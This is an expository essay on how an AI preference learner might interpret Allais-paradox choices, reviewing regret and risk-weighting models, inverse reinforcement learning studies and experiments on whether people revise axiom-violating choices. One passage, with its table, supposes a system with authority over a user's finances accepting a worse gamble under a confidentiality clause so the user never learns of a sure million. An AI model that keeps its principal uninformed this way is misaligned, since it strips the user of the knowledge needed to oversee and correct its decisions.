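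### Three accounts of one user

The degenerate pairs are absurd descriptions of a person, but several sensible pairs also fit the user who chooses A and D. Suppose the user's utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.79 for $1 million and 1 for $5 million, as in the earlier rank-dependent example.

- **Distortion.** The user wants to maximise expected utility, but the planner distorts the odds. It replaces each probability with a weight from prospect theory's function, with γ at 0.61.
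- **Caution.** The user cares about certainty for its own sake. The rank-dependent formula, with the same weights, describes what the user values, and the planner is perfect.
- **Regret.** The user maximises expected utility with a perfect planner and the true odds, but outcomes include feelings. Getting nothing has a utility of 0 in general, and of −2 if the user turned down a sure million.

The earlier calculation for the rank-dependent formula already shows that distortion and caution produce the choices A and D. The regret account gives

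A = 0.79

B = 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.79 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.783

C = 0.11 × 0.79 = 0.087

D = 0.10 × 1 = 0.10

so the user again takes A and D.

Philosophers take seriously the view that cautious choices can be rational even when they violate the expected utility axioms. Lara Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, a theory in which a rational person may weight improvements by a function of their probability. M-Phi's *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that ordinary expected utility is the special case where this function is a straight line, and that other functions allow the Allais pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the view that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences.

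Distortion and caution use the same formula, so they predict the same choice between any two gambles, and more choices of that kind can't distinguish them. This simple regret account fits only the Allais answers, but a learner can extend it by adjusting the feelings it assumes to suit each gamble. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that Richard Pettigrew showed in 2015 how to restate Buchak's model in this way, using the ordinary expected utility rule and a richer utility function. Schwarz would prefer to develop models of that type.

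The accounts can still conflict about what an AI system should do. Suppose the user is travelling, and a system with authority over their finances must accept one of three offers. It can take $1 million for certain. It can take gamble B, and the user will later get a report that mentions the sure million. Or it can take a slightly worse gamble, with a 9.9% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1.1% chance of nothing, under a confidentiality clause that prevents the user from ever learning about the sure million.

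| Account | Sure million | Gamble B with report | Worse gamble, no report | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.802 | Gamble B |
| Caution | 0.790 | 0.759 | 0.755 | Sure million |
| Regret | 0.790 | 0.783 | 0.802 | Worse gamble |

If the user merely misjudges odds, the system should take B. If the user values certainty, it should take the million. If the user only dreads regret, it should accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for secrecy, because the user won't regret giving up a sure million they never learn about. The system can't find out which case applies by offering the user the same three options, because describing them would reveal the sure million.

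The learner could instead offer gambles whose results stay secret. If the user still preferred the safe option, this particular regret explanation would fail. But the learner could replace regret with unease at having risked a sure million, which the user would feel whatever the result. It could also add a dislike of not being told the result, which would count against the secret gamble. Each added feeling makes the model fit the user's choices again and may change the advice the system gives.

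### Can any feeling count as part of an outcome?

Sometimes adding to the description of an outcome is clearly right. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes the middle-sized piece of cake when there are three, but takes the smallest when the largest is not on offer. These choices seem inconsistent, but the inconsistency disappears once the outcomes include manners, because the guest avoids the largest available piece both times.

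However, the same method can remove any inconsistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea violates transitivity, unless getting water instead of tea is a different outcome from getting water instead of coffee. If every outcome's description includes the alternatives, different choice problems share no outcomes, and the axioms cannot link a person's answers. A learner that accepts every redescription will never find an error, but rejecting them all would mean correcting the polite guest.

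In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) objected that redescribing outcomes to defend an axiom often saves it only trivially, because the axiom no longer applies to anything. They developed this approach for the Allais problems using existing theories of regret and disappointment, and found that the resulting theory could preserve the threatened axiom or reproduce the Allais choices, but not both.

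In 1991 the philosopher John Broome suggested limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. This rule would allow distinctions based on manners but exclude those based on arbitrary labels. But applying it to regret requires knowing whether it is rational to care about regret, which is part of what the learner is meant to determine.

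Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) formalise this idea in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They are motivated partly by medicine, where a doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let one die by withholding it. The doctor's utility then depends on what would have happened under the other treatment. Koch and colleagues define an outcome as a record of which option the person took and what every option would have paid. They show that preferences over gambles on these records can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still produce the Allais pattern.

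Their example is the common ratio effect, with $3,000 for certain against an 80% chance of $4,000. Following a regret theory by David Bell, they set the value of receiving y when the other option would have paid z to

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z))

where λ controls the strength of regret. If λ is at least 0.003 and the two gambles are independent, a person with this utility takes the sure $3,000, but switches to the larger prize when the winning chances shrink to 25% and 20%.

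If outcomes record only money, this switch violates independence, because the second problem is the first problem played with a probability of one quarter, and otherwise the person gets nothing. If outcomes also record missed payoffs, getting nothing is no longer the same outcome for both options, since a person may have missed $4,000 under one and $3,000 under the other. Independence then doesn't require the same choice in both problems, but it still constrains some choices. For example, if a person would take the first option whether a coin lands heads or tails, they must also take it before the toss.

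With λ at 0.003, as in this example, someone who wins nothing when the other gamble would have paid $4,000 feels regret as painful as losing about $163,000. Even with the smallest λ that produces the switch, the figure is above $10,000. The formula shows that regret could in principle explain the pattern, but it is hard to believe that anyone feels this much of it, and Koch and colleagues do not offer these numbers as estimates.

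They also state the extra axiom needed to recover ordinary expected utility over money. It requires people to be indifferent between options that give the same chances of the same payoffs, whatever the alternatives would have paid. A person with the Allais pattern can therefore satisfy the four standard axioms on the wider set of outcomes and violate only this extra one. The disagreement about independence then becomes one about whether it is a mistake to care about what might have happened. Baccelli and Mongin's dilemma remains, because the person still violates independence over the original gambles.

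Transitivity can fail over the original gambles too. Koch and colleagues describe three gambles with equally likely payoffs. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. Someone who only wants to beat the alternative prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, because each preferred gamble has a 5/9 chance of paying more. These preferences are consistent on the wider set of outcomes, because each comparison involves a different alternative. But a system that traded on the user's behalf by following them one pair at a time could fall into a money pump. Koch and colleagues let the decision-maker choose which outcomes to count. A preference learner has to make or obtain that choice before it can determine whether the user violates an axiom.

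### What added assumptions achieve

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one simulated example, an agent sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The model allows for hyperbolic discounting, which divides an outcome's utility by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the discount rate, so a nearby treat can briefly outweigh a better meal further on. The program uses the agent's route to calculate the probability of many combinations of utilities, beliefs about which shops are open, values of k and amounts of random error.

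One agent ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, making a detour on the way to the café. A model without the bias inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The joint model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, because the detour looked like an effort to avoid temptation. Evans and colleagues showed the same three journeys to 50 people, and 54% of them also inferred that the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split. In a separate test, 120 people gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it, which is better evidence that people reason about biases in this way.

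The program can discover temptation only because Evans and colleagues included it in the list of possible biases. They also decided in advance that the undiscounted utilities are what the agent really wants. A similar program could estimate an Allais user's probability weights, but the estimates would not show whether those weights are a bias. Checking the program against human judges has limits too, because agreement shows only that the program's assumptions about error match the judges', and people's assumptions about the Allais problems differ. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority.

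Beliefs add another ambiguity. An agent that walks towards a closed noodle shop may love noodles and think it slightly possible that the shop is open, or like noodles moderately and feel sure that it's open. Koch and colleagues prove more generally that a learner that doesn't know what probabilities a person assigns can double the probability of an event, halve the utilities attached to it and predict the same choices.

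Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list of biases by training a neural network to imitate an agent's planning. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption doesn't rule out the reversed pair, so they needed another. One version of their method first trained the network on tasks where the agent's rewards were known. Another started from a network trained to plan optimally, on the assumption that agents are close to optimal.

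They then measured how much reward a system would earn for the agent if it planned with the inferred rewards. On average over twelve kinds of simulated agent, the version with some known rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum, and the version with the optimal starting point earned 86.4%. The same network earned 79.7% when it assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent and 67.0% when it assumed a perfectly rational one. An exact planner did better than any of these when its assumption about the agent was correct, earning 98.1% of the maximum for an optimal agent.

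Without the optimal starting point, the average fell to 2.6%, but this version predicted an optimal agent's moves in new mazes more accurately, getting 72% right against 64% for the version with the starting point. The network had learned to predict the agent's moves while learning almost nothing about what the agent wanted, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. To use the successful versions on Allais choices, a designer would have to know what the user really wants in some gambles, or assume that the user is nearly rational by some standard. Choosing expected utility as that standard would mean assuming from the start that the violation is an error.

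A more modest approach is to adjust how much the learner trusts each choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the noise parameter vary with context, so that comparisons likely to be biased count for less. A designer who thinks certainty distorts judgement would discount the choice of A and learn mainly from D, while one who thinks people carelessly treat 10% and 11% as equal would discount D and learn mainly from A. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) instead assumes that people pay as much attention as is worth its cost. Its method uses choices from several environments to find a range of utilities and attention costs that fit, which at least shows how much uncertainty remains.

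People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. The observer might be a film service whose user is trying different genres. They first assumed only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the person by treating the most recent choice as the best one, but they proved that no method can reliably recover the rest of the person's preferences. For example, someone who watches thrillers every night may dislike everything else or like all genres equally.

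The observer can recover all the rewards up to a constant under a stronger assumption, which is that the person's estimates approach the true rewards and the choices follow the Boltzmann formula. The average error then shrinks over time. Suppose the person ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and romances 10%. If the noise parameter b is 1, the reward for thrillers is log(60/30), or 0.69, higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies is log(30/10), or 1.10, higher than for romances. The proof works because the person keeps choosing worse options, and the observer can calculate exactly how much worse they are from how often the person chooses them. The observer must also know b to separate the differences in reward from the noise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture similar guarantees for two other measures of error but have not proved them.

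Their theorems cover fixed rewards, with random ones, such as gambles, left to future work. Extending the weaker assumption to the Allais problems would make a lasting violation count as a value by definition. If a user kept choosing A and D after long experience, the observer would conclude that both choices were best, because the assumption rules out errors that persist.

Evidence about how a person decides could help when their choices alone don't settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann return to the poker game and imagine reading the procedure Alice follows. She wants the money if she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, but she wants Bob to win if she estimates that chance from his manner and calls when it is low. This works only if the observer knows what the quantities in her procedure stand for, which is much harder to determine for a brain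 than for a labelled computer program. Asking the person is easier but less reliable. A user who says "I thought 99% was much further from certain than it is" supports the distortion account, while one who states the odds correctly and still wants the sure million makes it less likely.

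## Do people revise choices that break axioms they endorse?

People often revise a choice when they see that it breaks a rule they accept, but they do so much less reliably for independence, the axiom at issue in the Allais problems, than for some simpler rules. The evidence comes from reflection experiments, in which people are shown how their choices conflict with an axiom and then choose again. If someone unknowingly breaks a rule they accept and changes their choice after seeing the conflict, the first choice was probably a mistake by their own standards. An AI system can't tell this from the original choices alone.

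### Rules that choose for people

Nielsen and Rehbeck ran the most direct test, reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They count a violation as a mistake if the person would not keep it after understanding what the axiom and the choices imply. They therefore had to find out which axioms participants wanted to follow, identify choices that broke those axioms, and see how participants responded to the conflict.

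In the first stage, participants looked at 18 abstract rules drawn with coloured circles. Each circle stood for an unknown gamble with prizes between $0 and $30. The picture for transitivity, for example, showed that if a participant chose black over grey and grey over white, the rule would choose black over white. For every rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or choose themselves. The experimenters paid each participant for one decision picked at random. If that decision was about a rule, they presented real gambles and either applied the rule or let the participant choose, as the participant had decided. The instructions advised participants to select a rule only if it would always give them the option they liked best.

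Six of the rules were axioms. They included transitivity, stochastic dominance and independence, along with three others.

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks p from p, q and r should also pick p when only p and q are available. Despite the name, this is a different rule from independence.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share a component, replacing it in both with another shared component does not change the preference. The original Allais choices break this rule as well as independence.
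- Consistency: someone who picks p over q should do so again when the same question comes up later.

Another six were control axioms, deliberately unappealing rules that reverse the real ones. Under the control for transitivity, a person who prefers A to B and B to C would choose C over A. If participants were selecting rules to please the experimenters, to save themselves a decision or because they hadn't understood the pictures, they should have selected the control axioms about as often as the real ones. The last six rules were meaningless and were there to hide the connection between the axioms and their reversals.

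In the second stage, participants answered 33 questions about gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck adapted these questions from earlier studies because such questions tend to produce violations. One pair tested the common ratio effect. In one question, participants chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and in the other, between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50.

In the third stage, participants saw every conflict between a rule they had selected and the gambles they had chosen, an average of six conflicts each. The screen showed the rule beside the choices and explained which choices would have followed the rule. Participants could change their gambles, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The wording was the same for axioms and control axioms, and the instructions told participants that their rules and choices did not have to agree.

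### What people did about the conflicts

Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 10% of the time, so they were not simply accepting every rule they were shown. But participants who selected an axiom did not follow it more often. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

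The table shows how participants dealt with the conflicts. "Other" covers people who dropped the rule and also changed their gambles, and people whose new choices still broke the rule.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
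| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| All control axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Control independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |

The overall results support correcting violations. When participants resolved a conflict by either dropping the axiom or changing their gambles, they changed their gambles 79% of the time, compared with 36% for control axioms. The difference also held among people who had selected both an axiom and its reversal. They changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 40% of conflicts and to fit the control in 19%.

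The result for independence is much weaker than the totals suggest. Participants changed their gambles to fit independence in 34% of conflicts with it, and to fit its reversal in 24% of conflicts with the reversal. The 24% represents only seven cases, so the laboratory data provide little evidence about the difference. On the common ratio question, where violations most resemble the Allais pattern, Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded 37 people who had endorsed independence and then violated it. Fewer than a third (11) changed their gambles to fit the axiom, while 4 dropped the axiom, 21 left the conflict as it was, and 1 made a change that did not resolve it.

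The results for dominance make it doubtful that the 21 people who changed nothing stood by their choices. In one question, participants could take a 10% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $16 and an 85% chance of $19, or a 5% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $3 and a 90% chance of $19. If the prizes are assigned to 100 numbered tickets from lowest to highest, the second gamble pays $1 more on tickets 6 to 10, $3 more on tickets 11 to 15, and the same on the rest.

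| Gamble | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–10 | Tickets 11–15 | Tickets 16–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | $2 | $16 | $19 |
| Second | $2 | $3 | $19 | $19 |

The second gamble pays at least as much on every ticket and more on ten of them. Yet 55 people who had endorsed dominance chose the first gamble, and 25 of them did not resolve the conflict after reading the explanation. They are unlikely to have wanted less money. They had not seen the ticket table, and more likely didn't follow the explanation or had stopped paying close attention.

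Participants probably left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. They left 31% unresolved the first time they faced a conflict for a given axiom and 40% the last time, though this rise could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, which charged people $1 for making their own choice instead of using a rule, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. People also differed in how much they cared about revising, with 48% ranking the opportunity to revise their violations of independence above a $1 bonus.

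Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested the independence axiom alone with 500 people online. As in the laboratory, more people selected the axiom (75%) than its reversal (25%). But once people saw their violations, they treated the two rules almost identically.

| Online conflicts | Number | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
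| Control independence | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

People who did badly on comprehension questions about the instructions were more likely to select the control rule. The two groups therefore differ in more than the rule they chose, and some people who obeyed the control rule may have been confused. Even so, the comparison gives no evidence that people correct their choices because they see the merit of independence in particular.

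The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their gambles in 27% of cases and dropped the axiom in 30%, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. If correction mainly reflected careful thought, one would expect the opposite pattern. People who obeyed the axiom also clicked sooner, after 28 seconds compared with 41 for people who dropped it. They may have felt sure about the axiom or been ready to follow whatever the screen proposed.

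One participant's comment suggests another explanation. This person had found the choices that broke the axiom the hardest to make, and ended up changing all of them to follow it. For someone in this position, the axiom works as a tie-breaker, and the revised choice reveals little about what they value.

### Does the correction effect hold for each axiom?

Other researchers quickly adopted the general conclusion. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reviewed 86 works that cite the experiment and found that 64% used it as evidence that violations are mistakes or that people are willing to correct them. They then checked whether the conclusion held for each axiom.

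Bayle and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and got exactly the published results. They objected to the statistics, which treated several choices by the same person as if they came from different people. The original analysis also gave more weight to people with many conflicts and to axioms with many questions (dominance had four, branch independence one). Bayle and colleagues calculated the share of violations that each person corrected for each rule, then compared the axioms with their controls.

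The overall difference survived, but it came from only two axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. There was no reliable difference for independence, dominance, branch independence or consistency, although branch independence did show one under the original statistical method.

Some of these four null results are more informative than others. Participants corrected 79% of their consistency violations, as high a rate as for any axiom, but there were only seven conflicts with the control to compare against, and only eight for branch independence. A test with so few cases could easily miss a large difference, so these results don't show that people regard the violations as deliberate. The evidence on independence is stronger because the online data contain hundreds of conflicts with the axiom and hundreds with the control, and the rate is 31% for both.

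Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. The average participant corrected 21% of violations of the axiom and 7% of violations of its reversal. The effect therefore appeared online too, but it was smaller than in the laboratory, where the same calculation gives about 71% and 17%. In the new experiment, 78% of participants selected the axiom, but 51% selected the control, a rule that would pick the option they had just passed over. Endorsement rates therefore call for caution, because some of those who accepted the axiom probably hadn't thought about it much either.

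Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains why people correct violations of some axioms more often than others. Independence, branch independence and dominance all involve gambles with mixed or combined chances, which people find hard to evaluate. Someone may like one of these rules in the abstract but fail to see how it applies to the choices in front of them, even with an explanation. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives only require people to compare whole options, so violations are easier to recognise and fix.

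This fits five of the six axioms. The exception is consistency, the simplest one, although the shortage of control cases may explain that. The choice of questions could also matter. Two of the transitivity questions had an option clearly better than the others, so anyone who gave intransitive answers had probably not been paying attention and would have easily seen the mistake. The consistency questions used options that people find about equally attractive.

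The same paper also says that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom. This is a different claim, because people who can't see a conflict have not rejected the axiom. If most participants had understood independence and disagreed with it, many would probably have dropped it, but only 16% did in the laboratory and 24% online. Larger groups kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that this can be reasonable, since a person may want to follow a rule in general and still make an exception. Neither experiment can distinguish considered exceptions from confusion and fatigue.

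### Splitting independence into simpler rules

If people have trouble seeing what independence requires, dividing it into easier steps should help. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement.

All the choices came from one decision tree. In one version, a person aged 35 can take a safe investment that pays $100,000 a year in retirement or start on a risky path. On the risky path, chance decides which of two choices the person faces at age 50. After bad luck, the choice is between $72,000 for certain and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. After good luck, the choice is between $150,000 for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000.

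Students saw these choices in seven formats, ranging from a single later choice with the rest of the tree hidden to a comparison of plain lists of final amounts and overall chances. Six axioms each require people to choose the same way in two neighbouring formats. Benjamin and colleagues proved that these six, together with transitivity and two technical conditions, imply expected utility. A person who accepts them all therefore cannot choose the Allais pattern without contradicting at least one of them.

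After students had answered all the questions, the computer showed them pairs of their choices that broke one of the six axioms. Students said whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices or whether the choices should be the same. They could then change either choice, both or neither. When their preferences were circular, they could rank the options or decline to. They went through these steps twice per session, and 237 of them returned two to four weeks later for a second session.

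Among those who returned, the inconsistency rate fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The next table gives the inconsistency rate for each axiom at the start of the first session and the end of the second.

| The choice should be the same whether the person… | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| sees only the current choice or also what might have happened | 12.9% | 3.8% |
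| has reached a later choice or is planning for it | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| plans the later choices alone or together with the first one | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| plans one choice at a time or compares whole plans | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| compares plans or the gambles they lead to | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| sees a gamble in stages or as a single list of chances | 26.1% | 8.9% |

The last row concerns the condition that links the sure-thing principle to independence for gambles with known odds. At first, students violated it more often than any other, but they then corrected most of their violations. This supports the idea that some violations of independence come from difficulty combining probabilities.

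Revising brought students' choices closer to every axiom except the one in the third row. Some students chose differently when they considered only the later choices than when the plan also included giving up the safe investment at 35. The regret explanation of the Allais pattern also centers on a missed certainty, so Benjamin and colleagues tested a model in which giving up the safe payoff changes what counts as a gain or a loss. The model predicts that people will take more risks afterwards. In the revised choices, about as many students became more cautious as became bolder, so a single shared reaction to the lost certainty does not explain the result.

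The improvement partly wore off between sessions. The inconsistency rate rose from 11.0% at the end of the first session to 15.1% at the start of the second, then fell again. Most of the returning students faced different amounts of money, so remembering particular answers can't explain the improvement they retained.

Benjamin and colleagues tested whether people change their answers simply because someone asks. As a placebo, they gave students the same opportunity to revise pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students revised 46.0% of inconsistent pairs towards consistency but changed only 1.9% of the placebo pairs, which rules out the idea that they were switching at random or whenever prompted.

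The placebos do not rule out pressure to be consistent. For both placebo and inconsistent pairs, the computer asked whether the two choices should be the same. A student who always said yes would leave every placebo pair alone and change every inconsistent pair, producing the same contrast without thinking about the axioms. Benjamin and colleagues also acknowledge that the word "but" in the description of inconsistent choices hinted at an error. Pressure from whoever asks the question is a larger problem for an AI system that talks to its users every day.

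The students' explanations suggest that some revisions reflected changed preferences rather than corrected mistakes. When they revised an inconsistent pair, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axiom, but a system meant to learn what the person valued before the questions should treat them differently. When students kept an inconsistency, 57% of their answers were that the situations really were different, and 25% were that some options were equally good.

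Removing inconsistencies also didn't make people's preferences much more stable. Students' initial choices matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time and their final choices 72.2%, compared with about 49% for random answers. Using a model that assumes expected utility, Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the variance of random error fell by about 70%, with no clear change in average risk aversion. In Boltzmann-rational terms, the noise shrank while the estimated utilities stayed roughly the same. This doesn't show that expected utility was the right model, because the calculation treats every departure from it as error.

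These results are more favourable to independence than Nielsen and Rehbeck's, perhaps because the rules were simpler. But the gambles were also milder than Allais's. Every outcome provided an income, and apart from sure amounts the only probabilities were 50% and 25%. Allais asked people whether they would give up a certain fortune for a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing.

### What a revision tells a learner

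A learner should keep separate evidence for each axiom. If a user ranks three holidays in a circle and fixes the ranking once the circle is pointed out, the system has good reason to correct similar circles in future. It has no reason to assume that the user would also give up the Allais pattern. One dataset can contain several kinds of violation. The lottery questions in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a study of aligning AI with human preferences, test dominance as well as the common ratio effect. A system that applied a single correction to all of them would be using evidence about one axiom to override choices that violate another.

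Unresolved conflicts need their own category. If a system showed 100 users that they had violated independence after endorsing it, and they responded as Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants did, 34 would change their gambles to fit the axiom, 16 would drop the axiom, 47 would leave the conflict unresolved and 3 would do something else. Counting the 47 as people who stand by their choices implies that only 34% of users want correction, while counting them as too tired or confused to make the correction raises the figure to 81%. Leaving them out gives 68% of those who chose one side, but assumes that the 47 would have divided in the same way. The system would do better to record these users' preferences as unknown, and to ask again in a simpler form if the decision is important enough.

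A system may learn the wrong preference even from a user who revises, because changing either of the two common ratio choices can satisfy independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck's counts combine people who switched to the gamble in the first problem with people who switched to the safer option in the second. A system that relied only on the finding that most people want to be consistent could push a cautious user into taking risks.

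Whether people want to follow the axiom is also uncertain, because the answer can depend on how it is presented and who is asked. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports the criticism that Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had endorsed an axiom and then broken it, which excludes anyone who rejected it from the start. Benjamin and colleagues add that a simple statement of an axiom can be seductive when the reasons for breaking it aren't mentioned, such as the regret a person expects to feel after losing a sure gain. Control axioms don't solve this, because showing people an absurd rule doesn't give them a good reason to reject a sensible one. Other experiments presented arguments on both sides, and their participants were much more divided about independence.

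## How much do people still differ after hearing the arguments?

People still differ a great deal after hearing the arguments. In the most direct experiment, the share of people who violated the sure-thing principle was about four in ten both before and after they read an argument against their own choices. More than half of those who violated it afterwards had complied with it before.

### Arguing against each person's choices

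In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problems, showed each person an argument against what they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. Violating the sure-thing principle remained the most common response. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small for much statistical analysis.

Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the test with real money and 147 volunteers from the University of Osnabrück. They answered 30 questions in random order, two of which tested the principle. The screen showed each option as a strip of 100 numbered tickets. In both test questions, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same under either option, so under the principle they should not affect the choice. The other 28 questions came from well-known studies and were included to check whether an online experiment would produce the usual violations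 of expected utility. It did in nine of twelve tests.

The computer then showed each person their two answers. Those who had violated the principle read an argument for following it. Those who had followed it read Allais's case for taking the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other. The instructions described these arguments as the views of some economists that nobody had to follow. Everyone then answered the two questions again, and a random draw determined which of each person's 32 answers counted for payment.

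| Before the argument | Complied afterwards | Allais pattern afterwards | Reverse pattern afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 54 | 31 | 2 | 87 |
| Violated | 32 | 19 | 9 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 50 | 11 | 147 |

The number of people who violated the principle barely changed, from 60 to 61, because 32 people moved to compliance and 33 moved away from it. Another 54 complied both times, and 28 violated the principle both times. The violations were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse at first, but after the arguments 50 of the 61 followed the Allais pattern.

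Some of these changes may be random, since people often answer the same question differently the second time. But if the people who stopped complying had each changed one answer at random, about half would have ended up with the Allais pattern and half with the reverse. Instead, 31 of the 33 ended up with the Allais pattern, so Allais's argument must have influenced many of them. The 32 people who started complying are weaker evidence that Savage's argument had an influence, because a violator who changes either answer for any reason will then comply. A comparison group that answered twice without reading any arguments would have shown how many people switch anyway.

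Humphrey and Kruse's results show that many people find Allais's reasoning convincing, but not that it convinces people more often than Savage's does. Of the 87 people who read Allais's argument, 31 (36%) moved from compliance to the Allais pattern. Of the 60 who read Savage's argument, 53% went on to comply, including at least 38% of those who had started with the Allais pattern. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive because 31 people moved to the Allais pattern and only 16 moved the other way, but those counts don't account for how many people read each argument.

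At least 59% of the people who began with the reverse pattern switched to choices that comply with expected utility, compared with fewer than half of those who began with the Allais pattern. Humphrey and Kruse suggest that people treat a violation as a mistake when nobody can give a good reason for it, and they know of no argument for the reverse pattern. If they are right, Nielsen and Rehbeck may have seen more correction because nobody could give a good reason for some of the violations they studied.

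Participants may also have changed their answers to please the experimenters. Humphrey and Kruse reply that people trying to please would have followed both arguments equally often. This is only partly reassuring, because such people might still find one argument easier to accept. An earlier experiment by Kruse provides better evidence. One group read only the argument against their choices, and another group read both arguments. The two groups changed their answers at similar rates, so participants do not seem to have simply followed whichever argument the experimenter gave them.

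Humphrey and Kruse planned to repeat the test with the common ratio effect and published further evidence on both of Allais's problems in 2025. Bayle and colleagues describe the 2024 and 2025 studies as large experiments that replicate and extend Slovic and Tversky's result. They see little conflict between these findings and Nielsen and Rehbeck's weak results for independence.

### Mistakes and deliberate violations

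A person who keeps violating an axiom may reject it or may not understand it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* describes a laboratory experiment in Bonn designed to tell these cases apart. The researchers kept the three stages of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment but changed several features they thought had favoured the axioms.

- They left out the control axioms, because a real axiom may look more attractive beside an absurd one.
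- They called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a decision rule. At the revision stage they told people what the assistant would have chosen, without calling anyone's choices inconsistent.
- They let everyone revise, including people who had rejected an axiom at the start and people who had never violated it.
- They showed all of a person's choices relating to one axiom together, so that a repeated violation would look like a pattern.
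- They matched the payoffs of both gambles to the same numbered tickets, which let people see what they would have won with the other choice.

The last change matters because it can reveal a reason to violate even stochastic dominance. One question offered these gambles:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–18 | Tickets 19–38 | Tickets 39–80 | Tickets 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
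| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of €30. The first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first dominates. But if the draw falls between 81 and 100, a person who took the first gamble gets nothing and knows that the other would have paid €30. Someone who dreads that outcome might take the second gamble while fully understanding the odds.

The experiment tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency that requires people to treat two gambles alike if they offer the same chances of the same prizes. It did not test independence itself. Branch independence is the closest substitute.

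The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and had changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violated it. Across 237 people and four axioms, 59% of cases involved no violation, 25% fitted one of these definitions, and 16% were unclear. Of the violations that fitted a definition, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

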